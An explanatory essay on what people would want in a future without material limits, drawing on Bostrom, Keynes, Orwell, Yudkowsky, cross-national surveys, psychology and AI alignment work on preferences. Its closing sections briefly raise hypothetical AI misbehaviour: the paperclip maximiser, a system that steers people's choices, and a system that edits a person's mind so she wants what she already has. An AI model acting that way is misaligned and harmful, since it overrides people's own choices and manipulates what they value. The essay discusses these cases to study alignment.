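# What humans would want in an ideal future without material limits

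## What is being asked, and why is it hard?

The question of what people would want in a world without material limits belongs to ethics and psychology, and is usually posed as a thought experiment. Suppose technology could supply any good, cure any disease and do any job. What would people then want to do, have and be, and could anyone describe the answer well enough to aim for it? Economists, novelists and philosophers took up versions of the question long before computers existed. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it up later because machines that could do any job would also need instructions about what to bring about.

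### Five steps away from the present

The most detailed recent version of the question comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asks what would be left for people to do if the development of AI goes well. He sorts good worlds by how much people no longer need to do. *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a review by Daniel S. Smith, lists five of these worlds in order.

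Marta, an invented bookkeeper, helps show what disappears at each step. On an ordinary weekday she brushes her teeth, spends half an hour disputing a medical bill, and keeps a firm's accounts until five. On the way home she buys food and looks for a winter coat. Then she runs for forty minutes to keep her blood pressure down, and studies Portuguese before bed so she can talk to her son's in-laws.

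The first step is fair institutions. Bostrom calls such a utopia "shallow". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* summarizes it as a society where scarcity, sickness and death remain, but the government shares things out fairly and everyone gets good free health care. Marta would no longer have the medical bill, but she would still have to work, shop and run.

The next step is post-scarcity, a condition in which material goods and services are available to everyone at almost no cost. Marta stops comparing prices and no longer waits for the sales to buy the coat, though she still has to choose one. She no longer needs her salary, but according to Smith, people at this stage must still work to put the abundant resources to use, so somebody has to keep the accounts. Not everyone accepts that post-scarcity is possible. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that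 scarcity in the economist's sense will always remain, because a positive price reflects a trade-off between uses of a resource. On this view, coats could still cost almost nothing, but "post-scarcity" could not mean the end of every trade-off.

At the third step Marta loses her job, because machines keep accounts better and more cheaply than she can. In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom names priests, politicians and prostitutes as exceptions, because their customers may insist on a human being. He calls the general condition "shallow redundancy". The writer Calum Chace explains in his review of the book that it is shallow because people without jobs can still make things, have fun and do unpaid work they like. In the evening, Marta's run still lowers her blood pressure and she still learns Portuguese from the textbook.

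The fourth step, which changes Marta's evening, is Bostrom's post-instrumental condition, a world in which no practical purpose requires human effort. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) gives the example of microscopic robots that condition the body overnight. With these robots, Marta's run does nothing for her health that sleep would not. Her teeth are already clean before she brushes them, and software that predicts her taste better than she can has already chosen the coat. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy", and most of his book is about it.

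The last step is a plastic world, where people can change their bodies, minds and desires at will. It overlaps with the step before, as the example of Marta's Portuguese shows. Hammerton says brain editing would make study pointless in the post-instrumental world, while Smith places brain editing in the plastic one. Bostrom told Bi that to add a language, a machine would have to read the current state of a vast number of synapses, work out what they encode, calculate changes that wouldn't damage memory or personality, and then physically make those changes. He thinks this would take mature superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and recommends reading and thinking until then. But a technology that could add Portuguese this way could presumably change tastes and moods as well.

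That undercuts Marta's answer so far, that she runs because she likes it. In a plastic world she could like anything, so liking running is no longer a reason to choose it over staring at a wall. She has to decide what to enjoy, but she can also change the desires she would base that decision on.

Chace doubts that any of this would happen, because in the past every solved problem has exposed several new ones, and he expects that to continue. Bostrom said on Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024) that humanity could in principle get nearly all the way there without advanced AI, by writing separate software for every task, but that one AI able to learn all of them looks much easier to build. The thought experiment does not depend on whether this future arrives. It can also be used as what the book, quoted by Hammerton, calls a "philosophical particle accelerator",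 in which extreme conditions break human values into their components.

### Ends, means and lacks

Each component is either final value, which is the worth a thing has for its own sake, or instrumental value, which is its worth as a means to something else. For nearly everyone, brushing teeth has only instrumental value. Talking with the in-laws probably has final value. Most of Marta's day mixes the two, and she has never had a reason to separate them. The five steps separate them because in each step she gets a result without the activity that used to produce it. If she still has a reason to run when running no longer benefits her health, then running must have final value.

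In *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, published in Arena Magazine, Ginevra Davis describes Bostrom as finding that much of what people call intrinsically valuable is valued in large part for its usefulness, and appeals to them less once it is no longer useful. But if Marta stopped enjoying her run on learning that it was useless, that would not show she had only cared about her blood pressure. She may have valued the run only because it was both hard and good for her. Losing activities like that would be a real loss in a world where human effort no longer served a practical purpose, and testing for intrinsic value by taking away usefulness would lead us to mistake them for mere means.

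Another difficulty is that most present wants come from lacking something, and fade once the lack is filled. Bostrom pointed out on the podcast that many cultures have had a legend of a land of plenty, such as the medieval Cockayne, where food is endless and nobody works. That was paradise to a hungry peasant with an aching back. People with full refrigerators and free weekends already have a fair part of it, but they do not think they live in paradise, because having enough food removed the longing for it.

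The wants that people can report most easily, such as more money, better health and less drudgery, would disappear in an ideal future because they would be satisfied. They help people choose the next improvement but are little help in deciding what to do once no improvements are left. Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, because they have held human lives in shape from the outside. Nobody has yet seen what shape those lives would take without them. He adds that planning a utopia is hard even for one person planning only for herself, because all her projects start from her present situation, and a life in which none of them applied would seem like someone else's.

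### What counts as wanting

There are three kinds of evidence or argument about what people would want, and their differences matter throughout the subject.

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose. For example, Marta states a preference when she tells a pollster that without a job she would spend her days learning languages.

A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. If Marta has had two free hours every evening for ten years and has mostly watched television, her choices suggest she wants something other than what she told the pollster.

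An idealised preference is what a person would want after gaining full information and reflecting well. Nobody can observe it directly, so any claim about it rests on an argument about how information and reflection would affect what the person wants.

Value specification means turning such material into a description of what people value that is precise enough for a powerful system or institution to pursue. Governments already do this crudely when they use national income to guide policy. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) traces that measure, along with productivity and profit, to conditions of scarcity, in which raising output was a sensible aim. It questions whether that aim remains sensible once output is plentiful.

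People have survived crude targets because the institutions pursuing them are weak. A clerk given a foolish order can question it, delay, or fail to carry it out. In Bostrom's best-known parable, those protections are gone. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, and powerful enough to do it, turns the universe into a paperclip factory.

A mistake in an order can do more harm when whoever carries it out has more power. Imagine a town with ten units of effort to divide between comfort and company, and suppose that a good life needs both, so that its worth is comfort multiplied by company. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. Now someone orders more comfort and forgets to mention company. An administrator who can shift only one unit from company to comfort produces 6 × 4 = 24, and hardly anybody notices. A system that can shift all five carries out the same order more fully and produces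 10 × 0 = 0.

The result depends on multiplying comfort by company. If the worth of a life were comfort plus company, the total would be ten however the town divided its effort, and the omission would do no harm. The danger of an incomplete specification therefore depends on whether human goods can substitute for one another. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for rationality and AI, takes the pessimistic view that a future missing almost any element of human values would probably be very unpleasant. Philosophers who think that pleasure is the only final good reject this claim.

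A clever enough system might work out what the town meant, but only if its makers aimed it at what people mean rather than what they say. They would then have to specify "what people mean", especially where people have never formed a view.

### How the question took shape

John Maynard Keynes posed the economic version of this question in 1930, during a depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. Barring major wars and large population growth, he thought, the struggle for subsistence could then be over, or nearly so. He expected this to be frightening, because evolution had shaped people for that struggle and without it they would face their "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom well. The rich of his day already had this freedom, and he thought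 most of them had failed to use it well. He suggested a fifteen-hour working week as a stopgap.

The short working week that Keynes predicted has not arrived. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom estimated that people work perhaps 25 per cent less than they did in Keynes's time, and have used most of the gain in productivity to consume more, much of it in competition with their neighbours. Keynes had distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by being better off than others. He accepted that relative needs may have no limit, but he seems to have underestimated how much of life they would take up.

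In December 1943, writing as "John Freeman" in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, George Orwell observed that nobody seems to want to live in the perfect worlds that writers describe. He argued that people can picture happiness only as relief. In his examples, the Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because they have enough to eat for once, and medieval poets sang about spring because it brought fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. He compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. He advised deciding which direction to move in without trying to specify the details.

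Orwell's evidence was about books, and a world can be hard to describe attractively and still be good to live in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, made roughly this reply in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a web page that opens with a list of questions, including whether eternal life will be boring, whether fun requires artificial danger, and whether "blissing out" is the highest form of existence. He held that human emotions are adapted to a hostile universe. We are moved by stories in which someone saves a loved one's life, but in a safe enough future nobody would ever get the chance. Present-day readers would find stories set there dull, but that wouldn't tell us whether the inhabitants were bored.

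Yudkowsky conceded, however, that a healthy emotional life in such a world would require adjusting people's emotions somewhat. If so, the approval of people with unadjusted emotions cannot determine whether the world is good, and it is unclear what should. He returned to the subject in a series of essays in December 2008 and January 2009, including *The Uses of Fun (Theory)*, which set out at length what an enjoyable future would have to contain.

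Bostrom's book followed fifteen years later. It is written as a week of fictional lectures and, as Hammerton observes, defends no central thesis. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that if things go well, "somebody somewhere will need to make up their mind" about what humanity wants from the future. He wanted the book to exist for whoever that turns out to be, whether staff at an AI company, a government or some wider process of deliberation, and hoped they would not settle on the first idea that occurred to them.

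Anyone facing a future without material limits would want to know how people say they would live if nothing stood in the way. They would also want to know whether those answers can be trusted, given that they come from people who have always lacked something, and what philosophers and others have listed as making such a life worth living.

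## What do people say they would want if nothing limited them?

Until recently, hardly anyone had asked people how they would live without limits. Economists often assume that people would take as much as they could get of anything good. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues call this the maximization principle. They tested it against an older idea, which they trace to Aristotle and several Asian religions, that even in a perfect world people would stop somewhere short of the maximum.

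### Perfection on a scale from 0 to 100

Their first survey used an online panel to reach 2,392 people in nine places, including Peru and Hong Kong. Their second covered 27 countries. The paper's abstract gives the second sample as 6,239 people, but the researchers analyzed 5,650 after removing those who lived elsewhere or failed an attention check.

Participants answered questions such as "If you could choose your level of health, what level would you choose?" on a scale from 0 (completely unhealthy) to 100 (completely healthy). They chose levels of freedom, pleasure and self-esteem the same way, with 100 meaning absolute freedom, continuous pleasure or unshakable self-esteem. The happiness scale ran from only sadness to only happiness. For intelligence and length of life, they could write any number, and those who wanted to live forever could write that instead.

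On average, people asked for about 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum. In the first survey, more than a third chose 100 for health, but fewer than one in ten chose it for happiness. The scales may account for some of that difference, because someone at 100 for happiness would never be sad, even at a friend's funeral, whereas perfect health has no such drawback. Most people seem to have wanted to keep some sadness, without necessarily wanting less joy.

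The average ideal IQ in the first survey was about 123, after the researchers lowered a few enormous answers to 228, the highest score on record. People were in effect wishing to be cleverer than nine people in ten, which not everyone could be, because IQ scores rank people against one another, with 100 as the average. If everyone's mind improved equally, scores would stay the same.

People who were asked to assume normal ageing chose a median lifespan of 90 years, a little longer than people in those countries live now. With a magic pill for eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, and 29.3 per cent wanted to live forever. These figures are less reliable than the others, because between the two surveys the median with the pill fell from about 200 years to 120 in China and rose from 150 to 500 in Peru.

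Wording also seems to matter a great deal. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes paying an online pollster to ask Americans, in early 2025, whether they would live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds at any time. Sixty-six per cent said yes and 14 per cent said no. Hornsey and colleagues had asked an open question, which people answered with a number of years or "forever", and had not told them whether they could change their minds later. Choosing to live forever is a much smaller commitment if people can change their minds, so both results could be accurate.

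Hornsey and colleagues predicted that ideals would vary with culture. They called a country "holistic" if its main influences were Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. In their account, people in such cultures tend to think that good and bad experiences depend on each other, that no state lasts, and that a person is inseparable from the people around her. Someone who believes this has less reason to want unbroken happiness for herself. As predicted, ideals for the self were lower in the holistic countries, averaging 74 against 80 elsewhere in the first survey and 72 against 78 in the second. With the youth pill, the median ideal lifespan was 100 years in the holistic countries and 150 in the others.

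A six-point gap could come from how people answer surveys, since people in collectivist countries, where the group comes before the individual, tend to avoid the ends of a scale. The researchers respond that the gap also appeared in the lifespans and IQs, where people could write any number. They also included Indonesia and the Philippines, which are collectivist but not holistic, and both were among the four countries with the highest ideals.

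The gap nearly disappeared when people described an ideal society. Participants set levels of morality, equality of opportunity, creativity, freedom from crime and five other qualities for their own country, and in the first survey both groups averaged between 71 and 73. Perhaps holistic traditions encourage modesty about oneself in particular. Hornsey and colleagues also say people may find an ideal society harder to imagine, which would make their answers noisier. They did not measure holistic thinking directly, and the cultural divide explains only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in individuals' ideals for themselves. South Koreans had the lowest ideals for themselves of all 27 countries but asked for the third-highest IQ.

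People who thought of themselves as richer than average set slightly higher ideals in both surveys. This is the opposite of what one would expect if having plenty made people content with less.

### How much money is enough

The same surveys asked about ideal income, but the answers were useless because some people seemed to have given their weekly or monthly pay. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) used a clearer measure in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*. They asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life, consider how much money they would want in it, and then choose one of eight imaginary lotteries with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time, so the researchers counted choosing it as a wish for unlimited money.

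In 86 per cent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, describes the shape of the answers: they peaked between $1 million and $10 million, dwindled to a small number at $1 billion, and then jumped again at $100 billion. Most people, it appears, either had a sum in mind or wanted everything. The share who wanted everything ran from 8 per cent in China to 39 per cent in Indonesia, with Americans at 32 per cent in the first of the two rounds. Across all countries it was under 25 per cent, according to Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*

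People who took the top prize tended to be younger, live in cities, and care more about power, success and independence. They were more common in collectivist countries. They were also more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems, though most still planned to spend it on themselves.

The University of Exeter's press release *Who wants to be a billionaire?* describes these ideals as relatively moderate. It says that the fortune of the world's richest person, then over $200 billion, would pay for more than 200,000 ideal lives, which assumes that each costs $1 million. At $10 million each, the same fortune would pay for about 20,000, and ideal lives for all eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth that now exists. So people's wants can be limited and still far exceed what the present economy could give everyone.

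According to Bain, the economists who responded said that he and Bongiorno had missed evidence that wants are insatiable. They cited the economist Richard Easterlin, who used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 in which people said which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The list included a second car, nice clothes and a vacation home. Easterlin concluded that as incomes rose, people acquired more of the ten goods but still wanted about two more than they had.

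Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the same data using all 11,865 respondents, where Easterlin had used selected groups. They found that people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants, and that a substantial share had none. Only about half of the respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

Reviewers objected that ten goods cannot cover everything a person might want. They have a point, because someone who owns all ten counts as having no unmet wants even if she longs for something else. But as Bain replies, the short list weakens Easterlin's conclusion just as much. The questions about wanting a lot of money do not depend on the list.

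One journal editor, an economics professor, rejected the paper, partly on the ground that very few economists believe people's wants are literally insatiable. Bain takes this as an admission that textbooks teach something economists know to be false. A kinder reading is that economics seldom needs the claim to be literally true. A woman with $50,000 whose ideal life would cost $10 million has a limit, but she will probably never get near it, so for most practical purposes she behaves like someone who always wants more. The difference would show only in a world of plenty, where the lottery answers suggest that most people would at some point have enough money.

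### Whole worlds are harder to like

These surveys asked about goods one at a time, whereas Holden Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports how people rated entire imagined worlds. He gathered descriptions of utopias from existing books, wrote some of his own, and had several hundred people rate the most appealing ones on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. In *Visualizing Utopia*, he reports that single features scored much higher. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial or gender discrimination each scored 4.5 or more.

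Karnofsky's example of what goes wrong is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis and the like. He finds that each sentence of the description sounds better than life today for most people. Yet when he pictures living there, he sees fake smiles and people half-heartedly playing tennis and wondering what it is all for.

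He thinks utopias sound dull because they leave out conflict, which people need for jokes and friendships as well as for stories. They sound homogeneous because a writer describing daily life has to pick a particular way of living, and any one way suits only a few readers. They also sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they could not list, so an invented world always seems to lack something. He suspects that an accurate description of the present would have horrified most people a thousand years ago, even though life is probably much better now.

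The highest-scoring description included almost nothing about daily life. In it, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they left others alone, and technology had made everyone rich enough to afford it. A utopia built around government scored terribly, even though the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. The top description also included a guarantee that everyone would feel fulfilled and have strong friendships, which assumes what a utopia has to deliver. A version without that guarantee still came third, so freedom appealed to respondents on its own. But each reader could imagine using that freedom to live a life she already liked, so the high score gives a planner little idea of what those lives contain.

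Karnofsky tries to get around this by describing a range of worlds. At one end is the present world with only cancer removed, which almost everyone would accept but nobody would call a utopia. At the other end is a world where everyone feels maximum pleasure all the time, which he expects many readers to consider a dystopia. His favorite is a waiting room with doors to several worlds, where people choose a door and can arrange to come back and choose again.

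nablatheta ran into similar resistance with a single sentence about post-scarcity. Only 51 per cent of Americans thought the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and live well while robots did the rest. A quarter were opposed. Suspecting that the robots had put people off, the blogger tried again with goods that appeared by magic and came at nobody's expense, and support fell to 38 per cent. A third version, in which everyone simply earned ten times as much after inflation, got 39 per cent. Many people were undecided, and the blogger admits to being confused by the results. Plenty of people would take $10 million for themselves, it seems, but fewer are sure that everyone should have it.

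Americans were even less enthusiastic about the kind of change that Bostrom's plastic world would involve. When asked about a cheap, safe and painless way to alter one's appearance at will, 23 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent were against.

### Hopes for AI

More recent surveys have asked what people hope AI will do for them. The largest is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). For one week in December 2025, Anthropic had a version of its AI system, Claude, interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and followed up on the answers. Claude then sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories.

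| Main wish | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Doing better and more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% |
| Help with organising life | 13.5% |
| More time for family, friends and leisure | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving society's problems, such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| Building a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

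When asked what they would wish for if they had a magic wand, people most often wished to be better at their jobs. Many described other wishes once the interviewer asked what better work would make possible. One office worker in Colombia talked about having cooked with a parent on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. People in Africa and South Asia were more likely to want help starting a business, and people in North America were more likely to want help managing a busy life, which fits the idea that people wish for what they lack.

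The respondents already found AI useful enough to keep using, and asking what AI would do "for you" encourages people to answer with chores. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) avoided both problems. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025 and asked them to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's came first, at 48 per cent, followed by helping people with disabilities, at 36 per cent. Technological progress and making life easier tied at 23 per cent. Hopes that AI might substitute for human contact, by providing therapy or reducing loneliness, came last.

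People are less hopeful about what would happen if AI took over most of what they do. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which Americans chose between two statements. Sixty-four per cent agreed that AI would undermine their sense of purpose by "replacing" people in most tasks, and 36 per cent that it would let them find more purpose by "freeing" them from most routine tasks. The wording probably pushed some people towards the gloomier statement. But on a separate question, only 15 per cent were confident that people would keep their motivation and purpose as AI advances, and 46 per cent were not.

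### The present with the worst parts removed

If Marta, the bookkeeper, answered as most people did, she would ask for excellent health, a lot of happiness and some sadness. She would like an IQ in the 120s, a few million dollars, and ninety years of life, or 120 if she could stay young. She would hope that AI cured cancer and helped her get home from work on time. Taken at face value, these answers mean she wants her present life without the worst parts, and only a limited amount of almost every good thing.

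A powerful system that tried to give Marta as much pleasure and as many years as possible would therefore give her more than she asked for. But if it gave everybody Marta's life, it would fail the 29 per cent who want to live forever and the smaller group who want as much money as they can get. Even someone who took every answer at face value would have to plan for people who want quite different amounts of the same things.

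## Why can stated and revealed preferences not settle it?

The plainest reason not to take such answers at face value is that they change with the wording of the question. The wish to live forever was more than twice as common in the poll that let people change their minds later as in the surveys that did not mention that option. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and otherwise saved nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. Other students read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of deaths instead, so that the certain option meant 400 deaths, and only 22 per cent of them chose it.

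Surveying more students would only have measured the effect of the wording more exactly, because a wording pushes most people the same way. Careless errors, by contrast, tend to cancel out in a larger survey. There may also be no neutral wording to use instead. "Nobody has to work" and "nobody's work is needed" describe the same future, but most people would probably prefer the sound of the first.

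### Good news and ordinary days

A poor, tired peasant would be delighted to hear that in heaven she will never have to work again and the streets are paved with gold. But Yudkowsky suggests in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) that two months after she arrives, it might not be so much fun. When she hears the news, she compares heaven with the life she is about to leave. By the third month, that life is far behind her and she has to find ways to fill her days.

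His remedy is to picture a typical day for someone who has had a while to adapt to utopia. Suppose Marta wants to give up bookkeeping for good. She sleeps late on the first morning and is very happy, but the test requires her to describe a Tuesday in the third month, hour by hour, including whom she talks to and why they want to see her. If she can't think of anything to write past eleven o'clock, she has learned something that she wouldn't have learned from a poll asking whether she wanted to stop working.

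This test can make a wish for relief seem empty, though, even when granting it was the best thing that could have happened. People seldom notice good health, and a typical day for someone who recovered from cancer a year ago may look like anybody else's.

Yudkowsky also warns against filling a utopia with things people think they should do but do not enjoy. He writes that endless hymns do not sound like endless fun, but no one can point this out because believers are supposed to enjoy praying. A reader who had spent two years at Bible college objected that the hymns come from an earlier part of the Book of Revelation, during the apocalypse, and that the closing description of heaven does not mention them. Another reader replied that people still widely imagine heaven that way. The objection does not weaken Yudkowsky's point, since he was writing about what people say they look forward to,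 not what the Bible describes.

In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how far people shade their answers towards what sounds good. They estimated how much Americans value 126 aspects of life, from their children's health to their social status, and asked respondents, among other things, whether someone might play down wanting each aspect because openly wanting it would look bad. These ratings explained 15 per cent of the variation in how much people seemed to value the different aspects. Children's health came top and status signals came near the bottom, as one would expect from people trying to look good. But helping others and global public goods were also in the bottom tenth, and people who cared only about appearances would be unlikely to rank them so low. The measure cannot detect people who have sincerely persuaded themselves that they would enjoy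 what sounds good.

### Mistakes about feelings

Even a sincere answer relies on a prediction of how the person will feel. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert called such predictions affective forecasting, and in the 1990s they and their colleagues began comparing them with how people actually felt. Young academics expected that being denied tenure, a permanent post, would leave them much less happy for years than getting it. Among academics who had faced the decision in the previous five years, those denied tenure were about as happy as those who got it.

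One explanation is that people who think about a single event forget what else will be happening. Wilson, Gilbert and their colleagues asked college football fans how happy they would be in the days after a game. Fans who first listed what else they would be doing on a future day made milder predictions than the others. Making this list resembles the typical-day test, so the result gives some reason to think that the test works.

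Some psychologists doubt that people are such bad forecasters. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the error came from mismatched questions. People predicted how they would feel about an event, and researchers later asked how they felt in general. When the two questions matched, the predictions were much more accurate. So Marta may be right about how she would feel about losing her job. The finding gives less support to her forecast of how happy she would be in a world without jobs, because that forecast is about how she would feel in general.

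### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as a model for what he called adaptive preferences, wants that people unknowingly adjust to fit what they can get. The economist Amartya Sen described the same problem in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020). Someone who has had a life of misfortune and little hope, he wrote, "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone raised in better circumstances.

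Sen's evidence includes a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, although Sen argued that the widows were more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. By her account, they seem to have felt no anger about these conditions until a government programme encouraged them to think they could change.

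The people who asked for 90 years of life, a little more than they can now expect, may have lowered their wishes in the same way. But Elster distinguished doing this unconsciously from making a deliberate effort to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Respondents in Hornsey and colleagues' holistic countries may have asked for less happiness because they had thought about happiness. Someone might answer 90 out of either resignation or wisdom, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

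### Lives unlike any we have known

A better questionnaire could reduce most of these faults, but probably not the problem that the philosopher L. A. Paul described in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends have become vampires, and they say they love it and would never go back. Paul argues that she still cannot choose in the ordinary way, by working out how much she would like each life, because nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one. The change would also alter what she cares about. Her friends may love drinking blood only because they now have a vampire's tastes, so their enthusiasm tells her little about whether the life would suit the tastes she has now.

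Paul's real example is having a first child. Critics have replied that a woman can ask parents who resemble her how it turned out for them, and form a reasonable estimate without knowing how parenthood feels. The reply has some force for parenthood because billions of people have had children, but nobody has yet lived in Bostrom's plastic world. Its first inhabitants would be in the same position as the vampires, since they could have edited themselves into liking it.

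### Choices made with too little

Economists have often preferred watching what people do to asking them what they want, because choosing, unlike answering a question, means giving something up. By that standard, Marta's evenings of television are better evidence of what she wants than her talk of learning languages. However, she watches television after a full day of work and errands. Her choice is evidence of what she does with two free hours when she is tired, but nobody has observed what she would do with sixteen.

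The gap remains even if she never makes a mistake and is never tired. Suppose she consumes an amount c, and her utility, a number that represents how strongly her choices favour an outcome, follows one of two rules. The first is u1(c) = ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. It rises more and more slowly, so raising c from 1 to 10 adds as much utility as raising it from 10 to 100. The second, u2(c), equals ln c up to c = 100 and stays at ln 100 above that.

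| Consumption (c) | First rule (u1) | Second rule (u2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

Suppose Marta has never had a budget above 100. The two rules agree in that range, so they predict the same choices for her. This is also true of gambles, as long as no prize exceeds 100. For example, given a choice between 50 for certain and a coin toss between 20 and 100, she takes the 50 under both rules, because ln 50 is 3.9 while the average of ln 20 and ln 100 is 3.8. Watching her choose within that budget for another thirty years would not reveal which rule she follows.

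Now technology gives her 10,000. Under the first rule she gains another 4.6 in utility, as much as from going from 1 to 100, while under the second she gains nothing. If abundance also took away something worth 2 to her, such as being needed at work, she would end up 2.6 better off under the first rule and 2 worse off under the second. A third rule, under which utility falls above 100, would fit her past choices equally well.

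Someone has to decide which curve to extend into the unknown range. A statistician might pick the first because it is simpler, but that would be her assumption, not Marta's choice. The choices of rich people with budgets far above 100 are some evidence, but they made those choices in a world where other people still had to work and had less. The lottery answers that Bain and Bongiorno collected suggest that many people have a ceiling, like the one in the second rule. But those answers are stated preferences, so relying on them brings back all the faults of asking people what they want.

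Gabriel notes that any observed behaviour is the best possible under a large set of reward functions, or rules for scoring outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples better, but her purchases would fit just as well if all she wanted in the world was to buy exactly ten apples followed by two oranges. Gabriel also notes that choices provide reliable information only about situations people actually meet, so they are a poor guide even to rare emergencies.

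Without further assumptions, choices do not even show that people are trying to get what they want. Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often use a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which allows for mistakes. It makes the probability that someone picks an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If tea has a utility of 1 for Marta, coffee has 0, and β is 1, she picks tea 73 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that she dislikes tea, so its utility is −1, and tends to pick what she likes least, so β is also −1. She still picks tea 73 per cent of the time, because the two minus signs cancel.

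Marta's choices fit both stories, and everyone would reject the second because of what we already think about people. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a general preference for simple explanations does not rule out such stories either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people do about as well as their limited time and thinking allow. A machine that assumed this could recognise a failed plan as a failure and still work out what the person wanted. This is a sensible way to interpret the choices people have made, but it does not extend them past 100.

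### Preferences as a target for AI

These faults matter more when somebody builds a machine to act on preferences. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions or values, and one of its standard methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from an AI model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

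Gabriel was among the first to set out at length why preferences are a poor target for AI. He compares them with other possible targets, including a person's instructions, intentions and interests. Besides adaptive preferences, he raises two objections to following revealed preferences. People sometimes want things that harm them, because of addiction or ignorance. They also have preferences about how others live, some of them malicious, and a system that counted these automatically could make other people less free. More broadly, he argues that nobody can work out what AI ought to do just from what people do, because people can be mistaken. He would align AI with moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

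Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the approach they oppose "preferentist". In its full form, it holds that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that an AI system should therefore satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or everyone's combined preferences if it serves many. Their central objection is that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons and values people built it from.

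That omission is especially serious in a world without material limits. A system that learns from Marta's evenings that she prefers running to sitting still does not learn whether she runs for her blood pressure, for the cold air or for the pride of having done it. Today it can serve her well without that information. Once microscopic robots control her blood pressure, what the system should offer her depends on why she runs.

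Sometimes people have no settled preference to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank these options, yet not think them equally good. A utility function must give each option a number, so it would turn her indecision into a ranking or a tie. An AI system that relied on it might push her towards a choice she had not made.

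Preferences can also change for reasons other than learning something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a machine built to satisfy whatever people currently want may end up changing what they want. This would be easy in a plastic world, where the easiest way to satisfy Marta might be to edit her mind so that she wanted what she already had.

They propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would leave a hard choice to the person making it and help her understand it. They accept that learned preferences are good enough for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade off one consideration against another. This seems a reasonable way to build an assistant, but the people it assists would still have to answer the question about the ideal future themselves.

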